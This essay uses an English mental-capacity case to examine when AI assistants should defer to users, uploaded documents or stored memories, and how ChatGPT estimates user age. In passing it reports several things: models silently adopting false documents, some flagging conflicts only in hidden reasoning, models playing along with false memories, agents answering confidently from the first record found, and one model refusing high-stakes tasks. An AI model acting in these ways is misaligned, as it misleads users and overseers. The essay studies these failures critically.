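A patient's word is the best evidence of how much her back hurts, but much weaker evidence of how long she will live. She may still have the right to decide about her treatment when she is wrong about her prognosis. English judges had to work out how far this right extends in the case of Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a nineteen-year-old who didn't accept that she was dying.

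### Sudiksha Thirumalesh and her doctors

Thirumalesh had a rare, incurable mitochondrial disease, which damages the body by disrupting its cells' energy supply. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* (2024) describes her as hardworking and determined. Despite failing kidneys and poor sight and hearing, she attended a mainstream school and was studying for her A levels. In August 2022, pneumonia and Covid led to respiratory arrest, and she went into intensive care in Birmingham. For the rest of her life she needed a ventilator to breathe and dialysis every other day, but she was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box.

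By March 2023 her doctors wanted to move her to palliative care, which aims at comfort. They particularly wanted to limit the dialysis, because it distressed her and, with her low blood pressure, could stop her heart. In July she went into respiratory arrest twice more. The NHS trust that ran the hospital then applied to the Court of Protection, which decides whether people can make their own decisions and, if they can't, what should happen to them. Thirumalesh refused palliative care and asked for more treatment than her doctors thought would help, because she wanted to stay alive long enough to try an experimental drug treatment in the United States or Canada.

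She knew her disease was progressive and might one day kill her, but she blamed her breathing problems on long Covid and thought the experimental treatment had a 50% chance of working. Her doctors told her she might have only days or weeks to live. The consultant in charge gave her a 25% chance of surviving until the autumn. A specialist in mitochondrial disease thought she was too ill to benefit from the drug, and nobody had made her a funded offer of it.

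She had some reason to doubt the doctors' timing. In October 2022 a leading expert on her disease had thought she was in its terminal stages, and ten months later she was still alive and arguing with the hospital. But her survival didn't support her view of the cause or her figure of 50%. She died of a cardiac arrest on 12 September 2023.

### Two judgments about disbelief

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, courts and doctors must assume that an adult has decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision for herself, unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They can't treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. She lacks capacity only if an impairment of her mind or brain, or a disturbance in how it functions, makes her unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate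 her decision.

Two psychiatrists told the court that Thirumalesh had capacity. Before meeting her, one of them had reported that she lacked it, but he changed his mind after they met. Only the trust argued that she was delusional.

Mrs Justice Roberts agreed with the trust in August 2023. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?* reproduces much of her reasoning. Roberts held that a person can use and weigh information only if they believe it is reliable and true. Thirumalesh didn't believe her prognosis, so she couldn't weigh palliative care against the alternatives. Roberts distinguished this from an unwise decision, in which the person still understands the facts and takes them into account. She added that a judge must be more careful the less certain the facts are, but thought the medical evidence in this case was clear.

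Roberts also had to find an impairment, although nobody had diagnosed one. She concluded that a year of painful treatment, on a ward where other patients kept dying, had probably affected how Thirumalesh's mind worked. The Official Solicitor, who represented Thirumalesh in court, called the trust's case circular because it used the same beliefs to prove both the inability and the impairment. Roberts replied that she had also relied on Thirumalesh's acute distress and her need to have her mother constantly nearby. This only partly answers the objection, because although the distress was separate evidence of strain, many patients would be distressed after a year in intensive care, and the strain may not have caused her disbelief.

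Thirumalesh's parents appealed after her death, and the Court of Appeal heard the case because it mattered to other patients. In July 2024 three judges overturned the ruling. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, whose author acted for the mental health charity Mind in the appeal, quotes Lady Justice King at length. King found that the requirement of belief came from a misreading of a 1997 case, in which Lady Justice Butler-Sloss had held that disbelief may indicate a lack of capacity. In 2007 another judge cited her for the much stronger claim that a person who doesn't believe something doesn't understand it, and later judges, including Roberts, followed him.

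King held that disbelief "may but not inevitably will" show that someone can't make a decision. By the end of the hearing, even the trust's barrister had accepted this. King also found that Roberts hadn't given good enough reasons for rejecting the psychiatrists' unanimous view. Because of this second error, she didn't need to apply the corrected test in full to Thirumalesh's beliefs. Her order only restored the legal presumption of capacity, but in her closing words, as Wheeler notes in *Testing mental capacity is belief a mandatory component*, she concluded that "this remarkable young woman had capacity".

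Roberts's ruling looks especially strict beside an earlier case, *Re C* (1994). C, a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who was a patient at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg below the knee. A surgeon gave him about a 15% chance of surviving without the operation. C had delusions of a great medical career and was confident that his foot wouldn't kill him. Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it. He decided that C believed it "in his own way" and barred the hospital from amputating without C's consent, and C survived.

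A woman with no diagnosed mental illness lost the right to decide in 2023, although a man with a serious mental illness had kept it in 1994. Both judges treated belief as necessary, but Thorpe interpreted that requirement generously. After King's ruling, a judge in Thorpe's position could admit that the patient doesn't believe his surgeon and still find that he has capacity.

Disbelief can still be a sign of incapacity. Wellesley, Wilkinson and Moore (2025), in *Wish to die trying to live*, distinguish people who won't believe something from people who can't, such as a patient whose persecutory delusions prevent her from believing a doctor. Requiring an impairment for a finding of incapacity also protects people who are only mistaken. Ireland has dropped that requirement from its law, so a rule that patients must believe their doctors would be more dangerous there.

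### Being right and being in charge

The Court of Appeal recognised Thirumalesh's practical authority, which is the standing to decide what is done, whether or not one is right about the facts. It didn't find that she knew better than her doctors. Philosophers disagree about where practical authority comes from.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that authorities are justified by the service they provide. Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner and a clinic sets her dose after each blood test. If she averages the clinic's instruction with her own hunches, she gets little benefit from the clinic. She should let the instruction replace her own weighing of the test results, because she will probably do better following it than working out the dose herself. Zagzebski's account of epistemic authority applies the same idea to beliefs.

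Raz's account of authority excludes matters where it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Without this condition, an assistant that knows more than its user about medicines would have authority over what she takes. Whom to marry is an obvious example of an excluded matter, and how to spend the last weeks of one's life seems to be another. But the condition doesn't specify which other matters to exclude, and people who disagree about a medical case will probably also disagree about whether it is excluded.

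Stephen Darwall thinks Raz's account leaves out what makes authority binding. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he describes authority as a standing to make claims on other people and hold them to account. If someone is treading on your foot, you can demand that he move, and he wrongs you if he refuses. Expertise alone doesn't give anyone this standing. A woman who ignores an excellent financial adviser may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser. Similarly, a user who ignores an assistant's advice about her tablets doesn't wrong the assistant, but she can hold its developer to account if the assistant cancels her prescription without asking.

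In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone should be in charge because they know best. He was arguing against government by the wise, but the point applies to any expert, including an AI assistant. Medical knowledge, however accurate, does not by itself entitle an assistant to decide what a user does.

A user has the right to make decisions about her body, but that doesn't mean her beliefs about how it works are correct. If she makes a false claim about a drug and an assistant replies "you know your body best," it treats her authority over the decision as evidence about the drug. An assistant makes the opposite mistake if it withholds safety information until she accepts its view.

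Practical authority also has limits. Wellesley and colleagues point out that a patient with capacity may refuse any treatment but can't insist on receiving one. They think Thirumalesh's doctors could in principle have declined to continue dialysis, though they know of no clear legal precedent for stopping treatment in this way when the patient has capacity. Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* reports that when a patient lacks capacity, disputes with doctors must go to court if talks fail, but even then a judge can't force a clinician to give treatment the clinician considers inappropriate. An assistant likewise doesn't have to help with everything a user is entitled to do, though she can still go ahead without its help.

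### Four combinations

Who knows more and who is entitled to decide are separate questions, so the answers can combine in four ways. Because almost every choice affects someone else a little, a choice in the table is the user's alone if she bears nearly all of the risk.

| | The choice is the user's alone | The choice affects others |
|---|---|---|
| **User better informed** | Allergy tablets make her drowsy, so she stops them. The assistant accepts her report and her choice. | Her mother's bedroom is cold, so she wants the heating turned up. The assistant accepts her report and checks that her mother agrees. |
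| **Assistant better informed** | She wants to stop her blood pressure tablets because she thinks she is cured. The assistant corrects her and leaves the decision to her. | She wants to stop tuberculosis treatment and tell her employer that she has finished it. The assistant corrects her and won't help mislead the employer. |

The allergy tablets are the easy case. She knows how she felt this afternoon, and a "non-drowsy" label on the packet would only describe how the tablets affect most people. If she would rather sneeze than be drowsy in meetings, the assistant has nothing to correct, though it could mention that a different tablet might suit her better.

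Now suppose she is staying with her mother and asks an assistant that controls the heating to raise it by five degrees. The sensor in the hall shows 21°C, but she is standing in the bedroom and says it's freezing. The assistant should believe her, because the sensor doesn't measure the temperature in the bedroom. But it is her mother's home, and her mother has to sleep there and pay the bill. Knowing the temperature doesn't give the daughter the right to set it, so the expert/boss fallacy applies to users too. The assistant should ask whether her mother agrees, or make a small change that her mother can easily reverse.

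The blood pressure case is harder. The user writes that her readings have been normal for three months, so she is cured, and asks for a plan to stop her tablets. The assistant should believe the readings, but they don't support her conclusion. The tablets are probably what keeps her pressure normal, and it will usually rise again without them. The assistant should tell her this first. It should then ask which medicine she takes, since suddenly stopping some, such as beta blockers, can be dangerous, and whether she has another reason for wanting to stop. If the tablets make her ankles swell, for example, her doctor may be able to prescribe something else.

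She might reply that she understands her blood pressure will probably rise, but would like to try a few months without tablets anyway. Her choice no longer depends on the mistake. The assistant can help her prepare to talk to her doctor about reducing the dose, measuring her blood pressure at home, and what reading would mean she should start again.

Or she might reply that she doesn't believe any of it and is stopping tonight. This is much like Thirumalesh's position, and the decision is still hers. The assistant shouldn't pretend to be persuaded, and it needn't repeat the argument in every message. But it should tell her how to stop as safely as possible and which symptoms need urgent help. She can stop taking the tablets without anyone's help, and doing so without this information would be more dangerous.

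An assistant can't properly assess her capacity from a chat, and her disagreeing with the assistant isn't evidence that she lacks capacity. If she seems confused about where she is, or writes that voices have ordered her to stop, the assistant should urge her to get help from a person straight away.

A user with tuberculosis could make the same mistake. A month into a six-month course of drugs, her cough has gone and she thinks she is cured. She asks the assistant to write to the nursery where she works, saying she has completed her treatment. Symptoms often disappear before the drugs have killed all the bacteria, and if she stops taking them now, the disease may return in a drug-resistant form. She could then infect the children. The assistant should explain this, refuse to write the letter, and urge her to call her clinic before she misses a dose.

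The assistant is only refusing to deceive people who would bear part of the risk, which doesn't give it control of her treatment. Any power to restrict what she does must come from the law. In England, a magistrate can order a person with an infectious disease to stay in hospital, but can't order them to take medicine.

### When the choice depends on the mistake

The hardest objection to leaving these decisions with users is that they may not get what they want. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize him without infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The woman with high blood pressure doesn't want a stroke. If she stops her tablets only because she thinks she is cured, someone who helps her stop is doing what she asks but working against her aim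 of avoiding one.

Mill thought that if the bridge is only dangerous, and not certain to collapse, people should warn the man and let him decide whether to risk it. An assistant nearly always has time to give a warning. Doctors have a legal duty to give one. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, that there was a 9% to 10% risk of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician thought that serious harm was unlikely and that women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy.

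The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The second part matters for assistants because a user may have mentioned something that makes a minor risk important to her, as a small chance of hoarseness may be to a singer. The court also held that doctors don't fulfil the duty by bombarding patients with technical information, and an assistant wouldn't fulfil it by giving a long list of side effects.

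*Montgomery* doesn't apply to software, and it answers the objection only for people who accept what they are told. Thirumalesh's doctors had told her their view many times. For someone like her, it helps to ask whether the choice depends on the false belief. She put the chance of success at 50%, but her family thought any chance was better than none, according to a passage of the appeal judgment quoted by Dignity in Care. If she would have made the same choice at 5%, most of her error made no difference to it. If the true chance was zero, as her doctors in effect believed, the hope of success was no longer a reason to carry on, but she may have had another. She told a psychiatrist, "I want to die trying to live", which suggests that the attempt itself mattered to her.

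We can't be sure what she would have chosen if she had believed the prognosis. She refused to discuss palliative care with her consultant, and one of the psychiatrists hadn't raised it with her. An assistant can ask a user directly, "If your blood pressure did go back up, would you still want to stop?" If the user says no, her plan depends on a fact she can check with a cuff, and she may agree to check it with her doctor before she stops.

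Wellesley and colleagues give three more reasons for not treating a false belief as a lack of capacity. People's values affect what they believe, as with religious faith or a patient's hope. Beliefs are also partly chosen, and Roberts herself wrote that Thirumalesh "refuses to contemplate" her prognosis. Finally, Thirumalesh's family held the same beliefs, and nobody would have said they all lacked capacity.

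The argument from shared belief offers good evidence that her beliefs weren't a symptom of illness, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true. The same applies to a user whose online group convinced her that she was cured. The argument from choice is weaker. Wellesley and colleagues set aside the long debate over whether people can choose their beliefs. They and Practical Ethics' *Court rules that patients have a right to disbelieve doctors* (2024) argue that a belief shaped by a patient's desires partly expresses her autonomy. But such a belief can defeat the desire behind it. A woman who badly wants to live may persuade herself that a lump in her breast is harmless, and die because she didn't have it examined.

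A better reply is that someone has to judge which beliefs are false. If doctors could take over whenever a patient rejected their account of the facts, she would keep her right to decide only while she agreed with them. In his comment for Dignity in Care, Mike Stone asks whether a judge would have ruled against a patient who accepted her prognosis but hoped for a miracle. An assistant that overrode users would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Even if it were right in 95% of its disagreements with users, 50 of every thousand people it overrode would have been right.

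None of these replies removes the objection completely. Some people will hear the truth, reject it and come to harm they would have wanted to avoid, and the law allows this so that adults can decide for themselves. An assistant can reduce the harm by returning to the subject when the evidence changes. If the woman who stopped her tablets mentions a month later that her blood pressure was 170 over 105, the assistant should remind her what it expected to happen and ask whether she wants to reconsider.

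## Private documents, workplaces and past conversations

An assistant can read a file that a user uploads, though it can't look at her blood pressure cuff. Suppose she uploads her staff handbook and asks how much annual leave she gets. The handbook gives 23 days, but the assistant expected 25.

A language model draws on two sources when it answers. One is parametric knowledge, which it learned in training and stores in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The other is the context, which is everything it is given at the time, such as the conversation, uploaded files and search results. For the leave question, the assistant should rely on the context. It never learned what this employer allows, so its answer of 25 is a guess based on other employers. Employers also largely make such rules by writing them down, so the handbook helps set the rule as well as reporting it.

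On the next page, under first aid, the handbook tells staff that an adult can take up to 8 grams of paracetamol a day. The usual maximum is 4 grams, and 8 can cause serious liver damage. Her employer can decide how many days off she gets but not what dose is safe, so the assistant should accept the handbook's leave figure and warn her about the dose.

### ClashEval's altered documents

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how six models handled documents containing false values. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia, each with a passage that gave the answer. They then altered the answer in each passage, multiplying doses, records and news figures by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They also changed names to varying degrees, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene or Blob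 Lawnface.

The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer, in percent.

| Model | Document wrong, model right without it | Document right, model wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (2024) | 31 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet (2024) | 40 | 88 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49 | 86 |
| Llama 3 | 53 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 84 |

Only the two OpenAI models override their own correct knowledge more than 60% of the time, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for models in general.

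Models were less likely to adopt larger errors from a document. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitated adults as 20 mg, while the reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted 30 when the document gave it, but it also accepted an altered figure of 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20. A misprint of 45 is more dangerous than one of 300, because a reader might believe it too. Sensibly, models also adopted the document's answer more often when they had given their own answer a low probability.

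The news questions most resemble questions about a private file, because the models hadn't learned most of the answers. They got 6% to 11% right without the article and 91% to 97% with it. So even these older models could use a document about something they didn't know. But they would have had little chance of spotting a small error in such an article, just as an assistant would have little chance of noticing that somebody had typed 23 instead of 28 in the handbook.

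### Newer models and quieter errors

Two years later, models still tend to accept false documents, often without telling the user. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote false documents for 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health. All five models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, could reliably answer the questions unaided. When given a false document, the models mostly chose its answer. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of replies mentioned the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned it more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in their replies.

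The researchers also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from a false document. Sonnet 5 tended to refuse when the stakes were high, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models rated plausibility, so an expert might order the documents differently. Still, the pattern matches ClashEval's and suggests that an assistant turning the first-aid page into a poster would be more likely to catch 80 grams than 8 grams.

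Models already distrust documents too much in some cases, so training them to be more distrustful could add to the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models told to answer from a text still fell back on what they had learned in training when the two conflicted. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop in accuracy, about 31 points, when the text was implausible. An assistant that makes this mistake could tell the user she has 25 days' leave even though the handbook it was given says otherwise.

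These tests all use public facts. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) observes that no widely adopted dataset realistically reflects companies' internal knowledge. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model treats private rules and public facts differently when they appear in the same file. Researchers could test this by putting an unusual leave allowance and a wrong drug dose in one handbook. A model would pass only if it accepted the leave allowance and flagged the dose.

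### Its wording, its force and its truth

The user and the assistant can both read an uploaded handbook, so neither has much more authority than the other over its wording. The user has a small advantage if the file is a scan, because she can look at the page while the assistant may be working from badly extracted text.

She often knows better than the assistant whether the handbook is in force. She may know that her employer replaced this edition in January, or that her own contract gives her more leave. But her word doesn't make the handbook's contents true. The leave figure is correct if the rule is in force and nothing overrides it, but the dose is wrong in every edition. The law can also override a rule that is in force. In Britain, someone who works five days a week is entitled to at least 28 days' paid leave, which can include public holidays. If the handbook's 23 days include public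 holidays, she is owed more.

AI agents are poor at working out which private record is in force. Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, generated data for an imaginary financial technology company and let agents search its sales, support and planning systems. One question asked which of several renewal proposals a customer had signed. Each proposal stated the last day on which its price held, and only one price still held on the day of signing. Another question asked who had the most unfinished work on the product roadmap, when the company had both an abandoned roadmap and a live one. Twelve agents, built on six models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tried each question three times. One of the 72 attempts was right. (The abstract gives 84 attempts, which doesn't fit the design.)

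The agents built on Fable 5.1 and Astra searched less on these two questions than on the benchmark's other six, and they never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record. Fable 5.1 did much better when a record identified the official source. Two sales systems held different amounts for the same deal, but a field in one system marked the other as official, and Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts.

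In another question, the contract record showed no discount for poor service, but a salesperson had promised one on a recorded call. Only 10 of 36 attempts were right. A user may also know about a promise that isn't in the handbook, such as two extra days her manager agreed to when she was hired.

The researchers work for Eon, which makes the benchmark, and tested eight questions about one company. The agents also had no employee to ask, and someone who worked there would probably have known which roadmap was current. When a user is present, an assistant should ask the user before it relies on the first record it finds.

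### A week off in December

Suppose the user objects that she read the handbook last month and it gives 25 days of leave. She has taken 20 days this year and wants to book five more in December. With 25 days she has exactly enough, but with 23 she is two short.

The assistant should first reread the page, because it may have missed a footnote or misread a table. If it still finds 23 days, the file is better evidence of its own wording than her month-old memory. But her memory is decent evidence that some document gave 25. The assistant could tell her that page 14 of the 2025 edition gives 23 days, quote the sentence, and ask whether she read the same edition.

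She might find a 2026 edition that gives 25 days, in which case she remembered correctly but uploaded the wrong file. Or the 2025 edition might be current but have an appendix, missing from her upload, that gives 25 days after five years' service, and she knows how long she has worked there while the assistant doesn't. Or she might realise that she was thinking of her previous employer, and the answer is still 23. Deferring to her would be wrong in the last case, and relying on the file could be wrong in the first two. If she can't check today, she can book three days and ask her employer about the remaining two days.

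### "You told me yesterday"

The system may have a better record of earlier conversations than the user does. If a user writes, "You told me yesterday that I can carry over five days' leave," and the system has kept the transcript, the assistant can look up what it wrote. The user may have remembered the five days but forgotten that her manager must agree.

Assistants often have no transcript of past conversations. Some start each conversation afresh, and others keep only short notes that software extracted from earlier ones. Users don't always know this. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes real chats in which people referred to conversations that the model couldn't see. One user asked if the model could remember their last conversation, and moved on to a new task when it replied that it couldn't. Another explained that a laptop had died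 during a conversation about physics, and the model appeared to play along, asking whether the user would like to continue.

*OP-Bench* tests for this kind of pretence. In 200 of its questions, the user refers to something she never told the model, for instance by asking whether it remembers her saying she studied in Germany. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, grades each reply from 0 (goes along completely) to 100 (fully resists). Without stored memories, the models' average scores ranged from 26 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 68 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers then connected the models to memory systems, which supply notes from past conversations, and every model's score fell to between 14 and 27.

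Notes made the models more likely to accept false memories, which is surprising because the notes gave them something to check against. The researchers analysed attention in only one model, Qwen3-8B, where the notes received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attempts to fix the problem mostly failed. Having GPT-4o mini criticise and rewrite its first answer raised its score from 27 to 47 with the simplest memory system, but none of the five fixes tested raised its score above 27 with the other memory systems.

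The benchmark probably exaggerates the harm from memory, because reviewers kept only questions where the reply with memory looked worse than the reply without it. The researchers also told the models to act as the user's friend, and friends rarely question each other closely. The scores are averages of graded replies, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that the model gave in 80% of the time. The questions are about what the user told the assistant, not what the assistant told her, so they don't directly test claims like "you told me yesterday".

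### Missing and mistaken records

In OP-Bench, the user's claim is false by design. In ordinary use, an assistant can't assume a claim is false whenever it finds no matching note, because memory systems lose much of what users tell them. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested several memory systems on long simulated conversations with 20 invented users. In the shorter version of the test, the popular system Mem0 stored 43% of the facts it should have. If Mem0 has no note of a fact worth storing, the odds that the user mentioned it should therefore fall by less than half.

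The notes that do exist may be wrong. No system's notes were more than 62% accurate in this test, and all but one system missed more than half the updates. In one example, a user said a new fascination with parrots had made her reconsider her dislike of them, but the system recorded that she dislikes parrots.

Chen and colleagues also had the simulated assistant make false remarks about the user, which she neither confirmed nor denied. MemOS, the system that stored the most genuine facts, ignored only 45% of these remarks. Memobase ignored 81% but stored only 15% of the genuine facts. An assistant's mistake can therefore be stored as a fact about the user without her agreeing to it.

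Several of the researchers helped develop MemOS. The figures are also already dated. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a newer system stored 97% of the facts in the same test and made 95% of the updates correctly, although these results come from the system's own developers.

Some notes in an assistant's memory have no basis in the conversation, and others exaggerate it. *MemGuard* (2026) gives the examples of a note that a user works at Google, which she never mentioned, and a note that she has an anxiety disorder, when she had only mentioned stress at work. Such notes can do harm even when a model could work out the right answer. In a case described in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's stored memory linked Tuesdays with doubling a total. The agent recognised that the correct answer to a new problem was 61 but still doubled it to 122.

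When an assistant has no record of a conversation, it should say so, without confirming or denying what the user remembers. It can usually carry on from the user's account. For example, if she says they had agreed on a blue logo, it can make the logo blue. When it has the transcript, it should quote the relevant lines, including any that show it was wrong.

An assistant's earlier advice may be wrong even if there is a perfect record of it. Suppose a user writes, "You told me yesterday that ibuprofen is fine with my blood pressure tablets." The assistant should check the combination again whether or not it said this, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys. If the assistant did give that advice, it should correct the mistake plainly.

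The user should also be able to see and correct the assistant's notes about her. If a note lists an anxiety disorder and she says she was only having a bad month at work, the assistant should delete the note. It inferred the disorder from a single remark, and she knows what she meant and whether a doctor has ever diagnosed her with one.

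## Age checks, and users with a reason to misreport

How far an assistant can rely on a user's word depends on her access to the fact, her competence to judge it, and her sincerity. A user knows her own age and the assistant can't look it up, so she has both access and competence. Her sincerity can be in doubt, because a fifteen-year-old who wants something that an assistant reserves for adults has an obvious reason to say she is eighteen. A user who says she only had a bad month at work, by contrast, gains little by lying about it.

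OpenAI faces this problem in ChatGPT because it applies extra restrictions to users under 18. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), the company said it was working on a system to estimate whether a user is under 18, and that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI's age prediction system came into use in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists signals including how long an account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The age a user gives is therefore only one piece of evidence, and the system can override it. When the system can't estimate a user's age with confidence, it applies the restrictions.

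OpenAI has called the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system automatically gives this version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom it estimates to be under 18. This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, risky viral challenges and content that encourages unhealthy dieting. When the system moves someone out of the adult version, their account stays open, and they get an email and a prompt to verify their age.

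An adult can contest the decision through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms she is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the predictions are "not perfect", but gives no error rate there or in its announcements. The only public figure comes from press reports. In March 2026 Sherwood News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* gives the same rate and says that 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, which would mean about 12 million misclassified. The 12% rate may be out of date, and nobody appears to have published a rate for adults mistaken for minors.

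### What "I'm an adult" is worth

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are minors. All 900 adults say they are adults, and so do 60 of the minors. Of the 960 users who say this, 60 are minors, so the statement lowers the chance that a user is a minor only from 10% to 6.25%. Its likelihood ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, compared with 99 for a user's statement that her hob was gas.

The 10% is plausible, since 100 million minors would be a tenth of a billion users. The 60% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

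Now suppose a user asks which songs were popular the year she was born, and mentions that she is 34. She doesn't need to be an adult to get an answer, so a minor would have little reason to say this except as a joke. If 1 minor in 100 would say it, only one of the 901 people who say it is a minor. The statement is now nearly conclusive, even though minors know their own ages no better than before.

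| Share of minors who say they are adults | Likelihood ratio | Chance that someone who says it is a minor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 1.7 | 6.3% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| 100% | 1 | 10% |

A company can make its users' stated ages less reliable by giving minors more reason to lie. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" with erotic chat but has since put it on hold indefinitely, The Decoder reports. If a stated age had been enough to unlock it, more minors would have had a reason to lie, and a stated age would have been even weaker evidence. For the same reason, an age that a user mentions in passing is better evidence than one she gives just after the assistant has refused her something.

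### Users who say they are 13

A claim to be a minor is much stronger evidence, because it normally brings restrictions that few adults want. Among the 960 users who registered as adults, if 12 of the 60 minors later mention their real age and 1 in 1,000 adults claims to be 13 as a joke or a test, then someone who says she is 13 has about a 93% chance of being a minor. Accepting a false claim also does little harm, because it mostly inconveniences the adult who made it.

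The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried this, according to Fowler (2026) in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers with accounts registered to adults sent messages about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* puts the number of messages at 982. The testers eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

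OpenAI's stated policy is to restrict an account when it isn't confident of the user's age, and an explicit claim to be 13 should lower that confidence. The testers were only posing as teenagers, so their accounts may have lacked signals that build up over months of real use, but that is a weak excuse for the result. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that the institute's testing was flawed, mainly because much of it may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, but the age test didn't depend on those controls. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that, according to the institute, ChatGPT also failed a test tied to the age assurance requirement in California's Adam's Law, which takes effect in July 2027.

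If a user says she is 13, an assistant can treat her as a 13-year-old for the rest of the conversation without waiting for her account to change.

### Two mistakes and a threshold

A service can treat an adult as a child or a child as an adult. Suppose the second mistake is *k* times as bad as the first. If the chance that a user is a minor is *p*, restricting her costs 1 − *p* on average, because it is a mistake only if she's an adult. Leaving her unrestricted costs *k* × *p*. Restricting her is the better choice when

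*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If treating a child as an adult is 20 times as bad as treating an adult as a child, the service should restrict any user whose chance of being a minor is above 1/21, or 4.8%. A user who says she is an adult has a 6.25% chance of being a minor, so the service should restrict her and everyone else who says so, including the 900 adults who told the truth. If the mistake is only five times as bad, the threshold is 16.7%, and the service should leave her unrestricted whether or not she has stated her age.

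Her statement changes the decision only if *k* is between 9 and 15. When *k* is 9, the threshold is 10%, which is the chance that she is a child before she states her age. When *k* is 15, it is 6.25%, which is the chance afterwards. Few people could say with confidence that the harm to a child is 12 times the harm to an adult rather than 20 times, so a service that relies on stated age alone has little basis for deciding.

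This explains why OpenAI also looks at behaviour. Suppose its system flags 88% of the 60 minors who claimed to be adults and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The 88% assumes that the reported 12% miss rate applies to these minors, and the 5% is invented. The system would then flag 53 minors and 45 adults, and leave 7 minors and 855 adults unflagged. A flagged user would have a 54% chance of being a minor, and an unflagged one less than 1%. Following the flag is now the better policy for any *k* from about 1 to nearly 120, so people who disagree widely about how bad each kind of error is can still agree on what to do.

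Even so, 46% of the flagged users told the truth. With a billion users, the same rates would put 45 million adults in teen mode and leave about 7 million minors in the adult version. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, points out that age prediction is ChatGPT's first line of defence because it has no natural obstacles, such as credit card checks. She asks what accuracy is good enough when a 13-year-old may pass for an adult. The formula doesn't determine that, because someone still has to choose *k*.

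No single value of *k* suits every request either. An adult who wants help with a tax form loses almost nothing in teen mode, and a minor is not harmed by getting the adult answer. A novelist who needs a violent scene does lose something in teen mode. If a child asks how little she can eat, treating her as an adult could be disastrous. OpenAI classifies whole accounts, which is simpler for parents to understand but applies the same age decision to the tax question and the diet question.

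### Adults who object

Soon after the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that ChatGPT had put some adults, including paying subscribers, in teen mode. It suggested that new accounts, late-night use and questions about subjects that interest teenagers may all contribute. A middle-school teacher who plans lessons at midnight could easily fit that description.

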